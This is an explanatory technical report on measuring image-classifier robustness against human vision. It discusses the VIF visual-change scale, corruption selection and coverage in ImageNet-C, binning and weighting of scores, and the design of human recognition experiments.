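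Measures have improved since 2006. DISTS and LPIPS run the two images through a trained neural network and compare the activity inside it. *JLD* (2026) tests 17 distances, including a new one also called JLD, on 699,534 pairs of damaged images. Both images in a pair came from the same original, and people had given them different scores. JLD put the image that people preferred closer to the original in 90.0% of pairs, and DISTS did so in 88.4%.

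Many of those pairs were easy. On the 24,623 pairs with almost the same PSNR, the new distance agreed with people 76.0% of the time, DISTS 74.4% and one version of LPIPS 65.3%, where guessing would give 50%. So even a good modern measure will often put two similar-looking images in the wrong order, although these errors matter less when a tester averages over hundreds of images.

Shen and colleagues chose VIF although they knew of these newer distances. They argue that it is well established, quick to compute and still competitive, citing a comparison from the paper that introduced DISTS. Their best argument is that one can tell from VIF's mathematics which kinds of damage it can handle, while the scope of a learned distance depends on its training data in ways that are hard to predict.

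### Other possible scales

SSIM is closer to VIF than it first appears. It compares small patches of two images on average brightness, contrast and structure, where structure means the correlation between their pixels. Seshadrinathan and Bovik showed that VIF's predecessor, the information fidelity criterion, always rises and falls with SSIM's structure term if one calculates that term in subbands. For a single coefficient, let *r* be the correlation between the original and damaged values. Then

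*r*² = *g*²*S* / (*g*²*S* + *N*)

and the older criterion, which has no viewer noise, is

½ log₂(1 + *g*²*S*/*N*) = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²)

So a higher correlation always means more information. VIF adds a comparison of contrast, which is why it can recognise an enhanced picture.

None of these measures fully models human vision. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Mantiuk, 2025) tested 34 of them against laboratory findings about sight. SSIM put too much weight on very fine detail, and a version that works at several scales reduced the problem. LPIPS correctly predicted masking, where a busy texture hides noise that would stand out on a plain wall. But the measures generally failed to predict contrast constancy, which means that people see equal contrast as equally strong in coarse and fine patterns once the patterns are clearly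 visible.

The choice of measure can also decide which of two corruptions counts as worse. Becker and colleagues give these averages for level 3 of two ImageNet-C corruptions:

| Corruption | PSNR (lower is worse) | 1 − SSIM (higher is worse) | LPIPS (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Frost | 9.7 | 0.297 | 0.394 |

Frost does far more damage than the noise by PSNR and SSIM, but less by LPIPS. This may be because the network inside LPIPS is itself sensitive to noise, which suggests a general drawback of using learned distances to test classifiers. If the measuring network and the classifier share a weakness, corruption that affects both will be rated as severe, and the classifier's failure will seem more excusable than it is.

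In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) scored image quality by how consistent or accurate vision models were on each image. They damaged 10,000 photographs in 250 ways each and recorded the answers of 75 models. They found that quality measures designed around human vision were inadequate for predicting these scores.

A scale that rates image damage by how often machines fail is useful for an engineer who wants to know whether a camera's pictures are good enough for a vision system. It would defeat the purpose of a comparison with people, because an image would count as badly damaged only because machines fail on it. If the scale were one minus the models' average accuracy, their average performance curve would be a straight line by definition, whatever their weaknesses.

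A tester could instead define damage by human performance. At the mildest level, people would make almost no mistakes, and at the strongest they would only guess. Vision scientists already measure points on such a scale, called thresholds, which are the amounts of damage at which a person's accuracy falls to a chosen value. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, for example, Parde, Zhao and Tong compare human thresholds for blur and noise with the performance of networks trained on damaged images.

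Choosing levels from human answers would make equal levels equally hard for people across corruptions, which no image formula can guarantee. But the tester would have to collect the answers first, and the levels would hold only for that task, set of categories and viewing time. Estimating how hard a single image is would take many viewers, whereas a computer can calculate visual information fidelity (VIF) for any pair of images without human answers.

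### Fidelity is not the same as recognisability

VIF estimates how much of the original picture survives, but a person can recognise a car without most of it. Hu and colleagues estimated how much visual change people could tolerate before their accuracy at spotting cars dropped detectably. The threshold was Δ*v* = 0.48 for colour jitter, which randomly alters a picture's colours, and 0.98 for defocus blur. At the same Δ*v* of 0.7, blurred cars were therefore well within the tolerated range but recoloured ones were well outside it.

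The high figure for blur makes sense because blur removes fine detail first, and people can recognise a car from its outline. Sheikh and Bovik counted only the finest subbands in their tests, so a blur that reduced fine detail to a tenth would remove most of the information VIF counts while barely changing the large shapes. Versions of VIF that include coarser detail should be less affected.

It is less clear why the figure for colour jitter is so low. Perhaps people rely on colour more than expected when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. If the VIF software measured only brightness, it would have missed part of the damage, and the true change would be larger than 0.48.

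Tolerance also depends on the photographs. For JPEG compression, Hu and colleagues found a threshold of 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose much smaller pictures have little detail to lose.

VIF does not account for where the object is. It gives more weight to textured areas and strong edges, whether they belong to the object or the background. In a photograph of a dog on grass, noise that covers only the grass could produce a high Δ*v* and leave the dog clear. This is less of a problem with corruptions that affect the whole picture evenly, but frost can cover the object in one photograph and miss it in another.

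Some evidence supports the scale. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the human accuracy curves for four kinds of noise, or between those for five kinds of blur. Within each of these families, equal visual change meant roughly equal difficulty. For dissimilar corruptions, however, human performance began to fall sharply at different points on the scale. Becker and colleagues caution that such measures describe how strong a distortion is and shouldn't be used to measure how hard the task has become.

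### Comparing people and models within one corruption

The usual reply is that the method compares people and models on the same corruption, so it never needs to equate blur with colour jitter. If people score 90% on blurred pictures with a visual change of 0.9 and the model scores 60% on the same pictures, the model is worse at that task, however easy or hard the pictures are. Stretching or squeezing the axis would move both curves together, and people would still score higher on the same pictures.

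This reply is convincing for one point on one pair of curves, and it explains why Hu and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each corruption and each collection of photographs. It doesn't justify applying one corruption's threshold to another without checking that people respond to both in the same way.

It also does not settle how much each part of the scale should count in an average. The equal weighting that Shen and colleagues use depends on the formula, so it is not neutral. In the one-coefficient example with *S* = 100, half of the scale covers noise variances from 0 to about 14, and the other half covers all higher variances. The top tenth starts at a variance of about 206 and has no upper limit. If the weights followed the logarithm of VIF instead, the stretch from 0.9 to 0.99 on the scale would count as much as the stretch from 0 to 0.9. A model that beats people only on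 very heavy damage would then look much better.

Equal weighting also affects corruptions differently. With the thresholds for spotting cars, only 2% of the scale for defocus blur lies beyond what people tolerate, compared with 52% for colour jitter. The average score for blur therefore comes almost entirely from pictures that people handle well. If a model falls further short of people on blur than on colour jitter, part of the difference may come from the scale.

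Data on a camera's operating conditions could supply better weights. Without such data, a tester can calculate a second measure, such as SSIM or LPIPS, for the same images and check whether the models still rank in the same order. This is a stricter check than reweighting, because a different measure also changes which images count as equally damaged.

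## Making the test images and checking that they cover the range

A continuous test needs images at every level of corruption, from intact to unusable. The tester must choose which corruptions to include, generate the images and then check for gaps in the range.

### Choosing the corruptions

Software libraries offer dozens of corruptions, and a set picked for convenience can leave out damage that matters in practice. Hu and colleagues started from a hazard checklist instead. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues created the checklist in *CV-HAZOP* by applying Hazard and Operability Analysis, a standard safety engineering procedure, to computer vision. Each entry combines a part of the vision process, one of its properties and a guide word such as "more" or "less". In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, "light sources", "intensity" and "more" together describe a light so strong that it overexposes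 the objects it falls on.

Hu and colleagues removed the entries that altering a single image cannot represent, such as faults in the vision algorithm and anything that unfolds over time. That left 954 of 1,470. They then went through 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a library of image-editing functions:

- 45 corresponded to a hazard on the list. Artificial frost, for instance, simulates frost on a windshield.
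- 31 of those could also produce a continuous range of damage.
- 8 remained after they kept one transformation per checklist entry: RGB shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

This procedure is better at removing irrelevant corruptions than at finding missing ones, because a hazard that neither library can simulate is never tested. It also doesn't account for how often each hazard occurs.

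Shen and colleagues used 14 corruptions from three sources:

- **ImageNet-C:** three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (Gaussian, glass, motion and defocus), frost and brightness
- **Albumentations:** blur, median blur, hue-saturation-value shifts and colour jitter
- **The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues:** uniform noise

Ten of the 14 corruptions are noise or blur, so a plain average over the set mostly measures performance on those two types. The set includes only eight of ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions. Gaussian blur isn't one of the eight because Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied it as an extra for tuning. None of the eight comes from the digital group, which includes contrast and JPEG compression.

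Two papers propose rules for choosing a more balanced set of corruptions. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) recommends adding a corruption only if it doesn't overlap with those already in the benchmark, so that robustness to one doesn't largely imply robustness to another. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) recommends covering many categories, such as colour changes and contrast changes, because natural damage usually alters several attributes at once. Shen and colleagues had a good reason to include near-duplicates, since they wanted to know whether people respond to them alike. A tester who wants a single score from such a set could average within each family of similar corruptions and then across families.

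Corruptions that look alike can also have different causes. Becker and colleagues note that defocus depends on the lens, motion blur on movement during the exposure, and some smoothing on the camera's processing. A program that tolerates artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from a moving camera. Becker and colleagues also compared two implementations called "Gaussian blur" and found that their levels 1 to 5 didn't match, so a tester should record the software and the parameter range as well as the name.

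### Generating and sorting the images

For a new corruption, the tester must also decide how far the parameter can go. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) did this for six simulated sensor and transmission faults by measuring PSNR and SSIM on 500 images per dataset and adjusting the settings until damage rose at every level and stayed within limits based on ImageNet-C. It did this before testing any model, so the difficulty couldn't be tuned to suit a result. The range for a continuous test should also be set before testing any model, but it should run from almost no visual change to almost complete loss.

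Shen and colleagues then generate the test set for each corruption as follows:

1. Draw a photograph at random.
2. Draw a parameter value at random, with every value in the permitted range equally likely.
3. Apply the corruption and compute the visual change Δ*v* between the two images.
4. Put the result in a bin, a narrow band of visual change. With *M* = 40 bins, numbered from 0 to 39, the bin number is Δ*v* × (*M* − 1), rounded down.
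5. Repeat until there are 50,000 images.

For example, a frosted photograph with a visual change of 0.71 goes into bin 27, because 0.71 × 39 = 27.69, which rounds down to 27. That bin runs from about 0.69 to 0.72. The software also counts how many images in each bin the classifier gets right, and dividing that count by the number of images in the bin gives the accuracy for that bin.

### Uneven bins and empty bins

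Drawing parameter values evenly doesn't spread the images evenly over visual change. In the new brightness test, most images have a Δ*v* between 0.6 and 0.9. The uneven spread does little harm because the score weights every part of the range equally, however many images that part contains.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images throughout the milder half of the range and 50% throughout the harsher half. Its average over the range is 70%. If a test set has 10,000 mild images and 40,000 harsh ones, the share of correct answers is

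(9,000 + 20,000) / 50,000 = 58%

Working out each half separately and then averaging gives 70% again. The imbalance affects only how precise each figure is. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for a bin with 1,000 images and 11 points for one with 20.

The way a tester draws the parameter also affects which photographs end up in each bin. Noise harms faint detail most, so if even the lowest permitted noise is noticeable, the mildest bins will contain only photographs with strong detail, which may be easier or harder to recognise than average. The tester can detect this problem by checking whether each bin contains a similar mix of categories and textures.

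An empty bin has no accuracy at all, so the software has to bridge it with a fitted curve. How much this matters depends on how far performance falls across the gap. If accuracy never rises with damage and is known at both ends, a straight line across the gap can misstate the average over the full range by at most

½ × width of the gap × fall in accuracy

If accuracy falls by 5 points across a gap of 0.4, the error in the average is at most 1 point. If it falls by 60 points across the same gap, the error could be as much as 12. Gaps near zero are usually less serious, because the accuracy on undamaged images fixes one end of the curve and a robust classifier loses little accuracy at first. Gaps where accuracy drops steeply are much worse. They also hide where the drop happens, which matters for setting a pass mark even if the average is nearly right.

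### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues measured coverage by dividing the range of visual change into 40 equal bins and counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. They applied this rule to ImageNet-C and to their own test sets for the nine corruptions that both include:

| Corruption | Coverage of ImageNet-C | Coverage of the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.436 | 0.872 |
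| Shot noise | 0.462 | 0.590 |
| Impulse noise | 0.385 | 0.641 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.564 | 0.974 |
| Glass blur | 0.333 | 0.949 |
| Defocus blur | 0.538 | 0.923 |
| Motion blur | 0.333 | 0.974 |
| Brightness | 0.590 | 1.000 |
| Frost | 0.436 | 1.000 |

For every corruption, ImageNet-C has five times as many images but covers less of the range. It still covers far more than five bins per corruption because the same parameter value damages some photographs more than others.

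The printed values are all multiples of 1/39, not 1/40. For instance, glass blur's 0.333 is 13/39 and its 0.949 is 37/39. This is probably because the bin formula puts only images with a visual change of exactly 1 in bin 39, which leaves 39 bins for the rest of the range. Counting a fortieth, empty bin would lower the figures by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The gaps are in different places for different corruptions. ImageNet-C's defocus blur has no images below about 0.2 or above 0.8, and its Gaussian noise has almost none below 0.5. Hu and colleagues had found similar problems in 2022, when they compared ImageNet-C with the range of damage that people tolerate. The benchmark's range was smaller than the tolerated range for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, but larger for brightness.

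The rule counts a bin as covered once it has twenty images, but that is too few to measure accuracy well in that bin. A tester who needs reliable figures at particular amounts of damage should set a higher minimum or report the number of images in each bin.

### What the gaps did to the rankings

When Shen and colleagues tested the full range of Gaussian noise, two comparisons between networks came out differently than on ImageNet-C. NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new, two networks trained to resist corruption, had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix_new did better over the full range. SIN did better than SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but worse over the full range.

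The second change fits how the networks were trained. SIN was trained only on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which forces a network to rely less on texture. SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs, so it probably has an advantage on clean and slightly noisy ones. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian noise images below 0.5, so its scores would barely reflect that advantage.

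Shen and colleagues attribute both changes to the missing half of the range, but the two tests also average differently. ImageNet-C's accuracy is the share of correct answers over all its images, so the most common amounts of damage count most, whereas the new method gives equal weight to equal stretches of the scale. If a gap at the low end has little effect on the new method's results, it should also have little effect on results from ImageNet-C's images scored the same way. Fitting curves to the results on ImageNet-C's images would show how much of the changes comes from the gaps and how much from the averaging.

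Hu and colleagues found a larger change with CIFAR-10-C, a version of ImageNet-C made from much smaller pictures. On its JPEG-compressed images, a network called RLAT was the best of seven at telling cars from other objects, with 99.1% accuracy. When the team sampled the whole range of compression that people tolerate, RLAT's accuracy fell to 94.4% and it tied for fifth place. The benchmark contained mostly mild compression, so it included few of the images on which RLAT did worse.

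These examples show that a ranking can depend on coverage, but not how often it does. Many networks may keep the same rank when coverage changes.

### Why two kinds of noise still have gaps

Even the new test sets cover only 0.590 of the range for shot noise and 0.641 for impulse noise. Shen and colleagues explain that the noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so evenly drawn values rarely produce a small visual change.

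The one-coefficient formula for VIF, with signal variance 100 and viewer noise 2, shows how evenly spaced settings can bunch together on the visual scale. Here the parameter is simply the variance of the added noise:

| Noise variance | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual change | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All five settings land in the top fifth of the scale. If the tester chooses the visual change first and solves for the noise, the settings look very different:

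| Visual change | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1.0 | 4.8 | 14 | 42 | 206 |

In this example the parameter is the noise variance itself, so the variance doesn't grow exponentially with it. The bunching occurs because the first small amount of noise destroys most of the information. Exponential growth would produce more mild images than steady growth between the same minimum and maximum, since the noise stays low for longer, so it probably isn't the whole explanation for the gaps. The lowest permitted setting may also already add a lot of noise, in which case the tester would have to extend the parameter range to lower settings, because making more images wouldn't help.

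If the mild settings are available but rare, Shen and colleagues suggest working backwards from visual change to parameter, as in the second table. The tester first generates a trial set and fits a curve that relates the parameter to visual change. The curve has to rise throughout so that each visual change corresponds to one parameter value. The tester then samples visual change values evenly between 0 and 1, reads the matching parameter values off the curve and uses them to generate new images. Because the same parameter value changes some photographs more than others, the new images won't be spread perfectly evenly over the range, and the tester may have to repeat the process several times.

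Shen and colleagues didn't use this method because of the computation it requires. It also wouldn't work well for corruptions with several parameters, or for brightness, whose effect varies too much between photographs. Keeping the first set and adding images only at the parameter values that tend to fill the sparse bins takes less computation.

The basic procedure takes about 1.5 hours to make 50,000 images for one corruption without a graphics card, or about 21 hours for all 14 corruptions. Running one network on one of these sets takes another 30 to 60 minutes. Testing 21 networks on all 14 corruptions therefore takes 147 to 294 hours, much longer than making the images. Even several rounds of resampling could be worthwhile for a test set that many people will reuse.

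### Weighting by expected conditions

Weighting every amount of damage equally makes sense for a general benchmark, when nobody knows where the classifier will be used. For a particular product, it is often more useful to estimate how many images the classifier will get wrong in service.

Software engineers call the expected pattern of use an operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the classifier fails in each and weight each failure rate by how often inputs from that cell will occur:

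expected failure rate = sum over cells of (share of inputs in the cell × failure rate in the cell)

Their running example used points on a square, divided into 62,500 cells. Dividing up all possible photographs this way would be far harder. A tester who groups images by amount of visual change needs only a few dozen bins for each corruption, although each bin mixes many kinds of photograph.

Here is an invented example for a camera exposed to frost:

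| Visual change | Share of the scale | Share of images in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 85% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The average accuracy is 69% if every part of the scale counts equally, and 87.5% if each part is weighted by how often it is expected to occur. The tester can compute both averages from the same test images, but should generate more images in the bands that will have the most weight.

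The weights are also uncertain, and Zhao and colleagues include that uncertainty in the margin of error. If heavy frost affected 20% of the images instead of 10%, and mild frost 60% instead of 70%, the expected accuracy would fall to 82%. An easily obtained collection of photographs may not provide good weights, because developers often balance their data across categories instead of matching the proportions in real use.

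Measuring the weights is difficult because VIF needs an undamaged original for comparison, and a real photograph taken through frost doesn't have one. An engineer could photograph the same scene through a clean and a frosted window, or use a quality measure that needs no original. Either way, the engineer has to check that the estimates match the Δ*v* scale of the artificial images.

Empty bins need more care when they have a large weight. If accuracy can only fall as damage increases, a cautious tester can give an empty bin the accuracy of the next covered bin with more damage. Zhao and colleagues use an even stricter rule for cells where the correct label is ambiguous, counting every input there as a failure.

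Weighting by frequency can also hide failures in rare conditions with serious consequences. If dense frost affects one image in a thousand, a classifier that fails on every such image loses only 0.1 percentage points of expected accuracy. For a car, a separate requirement for dense frost would be safer.

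## Measuring how well people recognise the same images

The number of corrupted images people can recognise depends on how long they see each image, which labels they can choose from and how carefully they work. Differences in these factors can therefore make the same classifier look better or worse compared with people.

### The experiment step by step

Shen and colleagues collected their human answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They based the design on the laboratory experiments that Geirhos and colleagues ran in 2018 and on the car-spotting experiment by Hu and colleagues. It works as follows:

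1. The participant takes a qualification test, which screens out people who have misunderstood the task.
2. One image appears for 200 milliseconds, a fifth of a second.
3. A noise mask, which is a patch of random texture, replaces the image. It limits how much the brain can go on processing the image after it has gone.
4. The participant picks one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair or knife. This is a forced choice, so someone who saw nothing useful has to guess and has a 1 in 16 chance of being right.
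5. Sanity checks catch people who click at random. Only answers from participants who pass both the checks and the qualification test count.

No participant sees the same photograph twice, damaged or undamaged, since the first view could give away the answer to the second.

The 7,718 participants gave about 16 answers each, for a total of about 70,000 on damaged images and 50,000 on originals. There are fewer answers on originals because one original can be used for several corruptions. Five people judged each image, so the 70,000 answers cover about 1,000 damaged images for each of the 14 corruptions. Split over 40 bands of visual change, that is an average of 25 images and 125 answers per band. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for one band would be at least 3.6 percentage points. Fitting a curve through the bands reduces this error, but the human curve is still much less certain than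 a network's, which comes from 50,000 images.

The official ImageNet labels can't replace participants' answers on the original images. Hu and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the photographs took as long as they needed, while participants get a fifth of a second and make some mistakes even on clean pictures.

Small differences in presentation can also matter. In some of the 2018 experiments, people saw images 256 pixels wide while the networks saw only the central 224 pixels. Three participants later repeated the contrast experiment using images without JPEG compression and scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average.

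### Translating 1,000 classes into 16

People usually call a German shepherd a dog, but an ImageNet classifier divides its probability among 1,000 classes, including individual dog breeds. To compare people with classifiers, Geirhos and colleagues matched ImageNet classes to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. They ignored classes that fit none of the categories.

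A tester still needs a rule for combining the probabilities within each category. The 2018 study added them up and chose the category with the highest total. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues averaged them instead and argued that this is optimal. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) chose the category containing the most probable class.

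An invented example shows that all three rules can give different answers for the same picture:

| Category | Classes | Probability of each class | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 110 | 0.004 | 0.44 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Cat | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bottle | 7 | 0.10 for one, 0.005 for the rest | 0.13 | 0.019 | 0.100 |

The network's answer is "dog" by the sum, "cat" by the average and "bottle" by the highest class.

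The argument for averaging is about how common each category is. A network that has seen equal numbers of photographs from 1,000 classes should expect a dog 110 times in 1,000 before it looks at the picture, and a cat 5 times in 1,000. If the experiment shows equally many dogs and cats, that expectation is wrong. Bayes' rule corrects it by multiplying each category's total by its new frequency and dividing by its old one. For a category with *k* classes, this gives

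sum × (1/16) / (*k*/1000)

The constants are the same for every category, so the category with the highest average, the sum divided by *k*, is chosen. But if a tester draws photographs at random from ImageNet, dogs are more common, so the sum is the better rule. Shen and colleagues cite the 2018 study for their mapping, which suggests they used the sum.

On clean pictures one class usually gets most of the probability, so the rules agree. They are more likely to differ on badly damaged pictures, where the probability is spread over more classes. In 2018, ResNet-152 classified many pictures with phase noise, which scrambles how the patterns in an image line up, as "dog" or "bird". ImageNet has many classes of both animals, so summing their probabilities may have contributed. Summing can't be the whole explanation, because the same network classified almost all pictures with strong uniform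 noise as "bottle".

The mapping also makes the task easier. A network that switches from "beagle" to "foxhound" when noise is added is still consistent, because both breeds fall in the same one of the 16 categories. The 16-category scores used to compare networks with people therefore cannot be compared with scores on all 1,000 classes.

### What a fair time limit is

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does on a particular occasion (performance). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know something about gravity, and poor motor control may hide it. Firestone recommends making comparisons between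 people and machines fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

Showing people each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, makes the comparison with a classifier fairer. A standard image classifier passes information forward through its layers once. The human brain also sends signals backwards, and a person with more time can move their eyes and reason about what the object might be. The brief view and mask reduce these advantages, though they may not remove them completely. People can still reliably recognise ordinary pictures in less than 200 milliseconds. They must also choose from a fixed set of answers, as a classifier does, because they could otherwise give a partial description such as "something with fur".

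These limits make sense for comparing a network with the first, rapid stage of human vision, and Geirhos and colleagues accordingly wrote in 2021 that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance". They make less sense for deciding whether a camera system can replace a driver, who may have several seconds to work out what a frosted sign says. The 200-millisecond curve underestimates what that driver can do, so a network could beat the curve and still be worse than the driver. The brief view is more realistic for emergencies such as a child running into the road, which may allow only a glance.

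Some newer models also don't fit the original reasoning. A vision-language model that writes out several steps before answering does more than one forward pass, so it would be fairer to give people more time as well.

The way people respond can also hide their competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that additional task demands can similarly mask a model's abilities. In the 2018 experiments, participants had 1.5 seconds to find and click one of 16 icons, and the 1.9% of trials in which they failed to click counted as mistakes. They had practised for about ten minutes, whereas someone who gives 16 answers online has little time to learn where the buttons are.

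A tester can measure how much the time limit matters by showing some images for 200 milliseconds, some for a second and some for as long as people want. Parde and colleagues instead made a picture gradually clearer until the participant recognised it. This finds a threshold directly, but by then the participant has also had more time with the picture, and an early wrong guess might affect later ones.

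### Laboratory or crowd

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested people in a laboratory so that they could control the viewing conditions. Participants passed an eyesight test, then sat in a dark room 107 centimetres from a calibrated screen. People tested at home may sit closer or farther away, which changes how blur and noise look. Their screens may be too dim for low-contrast pictures, and they may be doing something else at the same time.

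Shen and colleagues wanted to know how well people do on average, so they preferred to have many participants. The table also includes *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), which collected labels for 10,000 small undamaged photographs online, without a time limit.

| Study | Setting | People | Answers | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Laboratory | 3 to 6 per experiment | 82,880 | 1,120 to 1,280 per experiment |
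| Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 | Laboratory | 90 | 85,120 | about 950 |
| *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* | Online | 2,571 | 511,400 | about 200 |
| Shen and colleagues | Online | 7,718 | about 120,000 | about 16 |

Li and colleagues also used a laboratory for LAION-C, with 19 participants and 11,400 trials.

With many trials per person, a researcher can measure each individual well and see whether different people show the same pattern. If everyone sees the same images, as in the 2021 study, the researcher can also compare which images people and networks get wrong. But a few people may not represent the population. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of five participants has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many trials each one completes. The participants in the 2018 study were all students,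 and one was also an author of the paper.

People also get tired in long sessions, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, and algorithms don't. People may improve with practice too, so someone who has seen a thousand noisy pictures may no longer be typical. Each person gives only 16 answers, so neither effect has much time to develop.

The main risk with a crowd is inattention. If a participant answers at random in a share *L* of trials, then

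observed accuracy = (1 − *L*) × true accuracy + *L*/16

With *L* at 5%, a true accuracy of 98% falls to 93.4%, but a true accuracy of 20% falls only to 19.3%. Inattention therefore lowers the human curve mostly for easy images, which can make a network look better than people on lightly corrupted ones.

Sanity checks remove the worst participants, but someone who passes them may still sometimes look away and guess. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) estimated the rate of random answers by giving each Mechanical Turk participant ten trials with a simple blue circle or triangle, then corrected for that rate. Ten trials are too few to judge one person precisely, but they give a useful average over a large group.

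Crowd workers seem a reasonable choice for measuring average performance over the whole range of damage, provided the tester corrects for inattention. Results for brightness and contrast depend most on the screen, so it would be worth repeating that part of the experiment, at least partly, in a laboratory.

### Average or best observer

The date at which classifiers match human performance can shift by years depending on whether the people tested are trained. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person at ImageNet classification, and another three to reach that of a trained person. That task requires people to know all 1,000 classes. The difference should be smaller with 16 categories such as "dog", which people recognise without training, although practice with corrupted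 images might still help.

Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, since people also make mistakes. This is a good argument for measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect, but the people measured don't have to be average. If a system replaces a radiologist, for example, it should be compared with radiologists.

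Five answers per image also allow a majority vote. If each person independently has a 70% chance of being right, at least three out of five will be right 84% of the time. Voting removes many careless errors, but it measures the accuracy of a group, which is a harder standard than the accuracy of the one person the machine would replace.

### The problem with human consistency

Shen and colleagues did not allow anyone to see the same photograph twice, so they could not measure one person's prediction consistency. Their human consistency score instead compares different people's answers to the original and damaged versions of an image. The score therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as the effect of the damage.

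These disagreements exist even without damage. Suppose 90% of people call a clean picture a dog and 10% call it a cat. Two randomly chosen people will give the same answer with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Comparing each answer with the majority's answer would give 0.90. Either way, human consistency for such a picture starts below 1. A network that always gives the same output for the same image starts at 1, and Shen and colleagues set the networks' curves to start at that value.

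Shen and colleagues found that all the networks, including AlexNet, were more consistent than people when Gaussian noise caused only a small visual change. AlexNet mislabels over 40% of clean ImageNet photographs, so its lead at these noise levels is probably due mostly to how consistency is measured.

For example, suppose human consistency is 0.90 on clean images and stays there until a visual change of 0.8. A network's consistency starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.90 at a visual change of 0.5. The network is ahead throughout the first half of the range, by an average of 5 percentage points, even though by the end of that half the damage has changed one in ten of its answers and hasn't affected people at all.

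The error always favours the network, so it can't explain a result in which people are more consistent. It could explain a finding that a network matches or beats people on consistency, which makes that finding much weaker, especially at low corruption levels. Accuracy doesn't have this problem because it compares every answer with the same official label.

Hu and colleagues partly avoided the problem in 2022 by looking for a drop in human consistency from its value on the 5% of images with the least visual change. A tester could similarly divide each whole curve by its starting value. In the example, the human curve would then stay at 1 while the network's fell to 0.90.

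Another option is to put networks at the same disadvantage by comparing one network's answer on the damaged image with a separately trained copy's answer on the original. Testing the same people twice, with a long break in between, would be more direct. The three participants who repeated the contrast experiment in 2018 waited about six months to reduce the effect of memory. Retesting is feasible with a few laboratory participants but difficult with thousands of anonymous ones.

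### Reusing human answers for similar corruptions

Every new corruption normally needs a new human experiment. Shen and colleagues propose reusing the human data from one corruption for another when both affect people similarly. Among their 14 corruptions, all four kinds of noise formed one such group, and every kind of blur except motion blur formed another. The other five corruptions each needed their own data. If these groups are right, seven experiments could have been enough to cover all 14 corruptions.

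They put corruptions in the same group if the 83% confidence intervals around the human curves overlapped. The unusual figure has a simple explanation. If two estimates have the same standard error *s*, their difference is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds

1.96 × √2 × *s* = 2.77*s*

Two intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are more than two half-widths apart. Each half-width should therefore be about 1.39*s*, which corresponds to 83% confidence. Intervals at 95% confidence can overlap even when the difference is significant.

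Shen and colleagues suggest a quick test to avoid collecting full curves first. Participants see damaged images and say whether the same corruption produced them. If their answers are no better than guessing, the tester treats the corruptions as similar and reuses the existing human data. This cut the work from about 5.55 hours to 5 minutes. The longer figure matches 10,000 answers (2,000 images, five people each) at two seconds per answer.

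With both methods, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The less data a tester collects, the wider the intervals become and the more corruptions appear similar. The quick test can also miss a real difference. If each answer takes two seconds, a minute gives 30 answers. People who answer correctly 60% of the time would get about 18 right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

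An equivalence test would be more convincing. The tester decides how large a difference is acceptable, say 3 percentage points, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. At 80% accuracy, this takes at least 960 independent answers per corruption at a given amount of damage, even if the observed difference is zero. Shen and colleagues have an average of 125 per band. Pooling neighbouring bands would bring them closer to 960, but they could easily have missed a small difference between, say, glass blur and defocus blur.

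Shen and colleagues call their quick test naive and list some of its limitations. The results can depend heavily on who takes part, so they recommend choosing people with normal eyesight and a basic knowledge of image corruptions. The test can also miss useful matches, because two corruptions may look completely different and still make objects equally hard to recognise.

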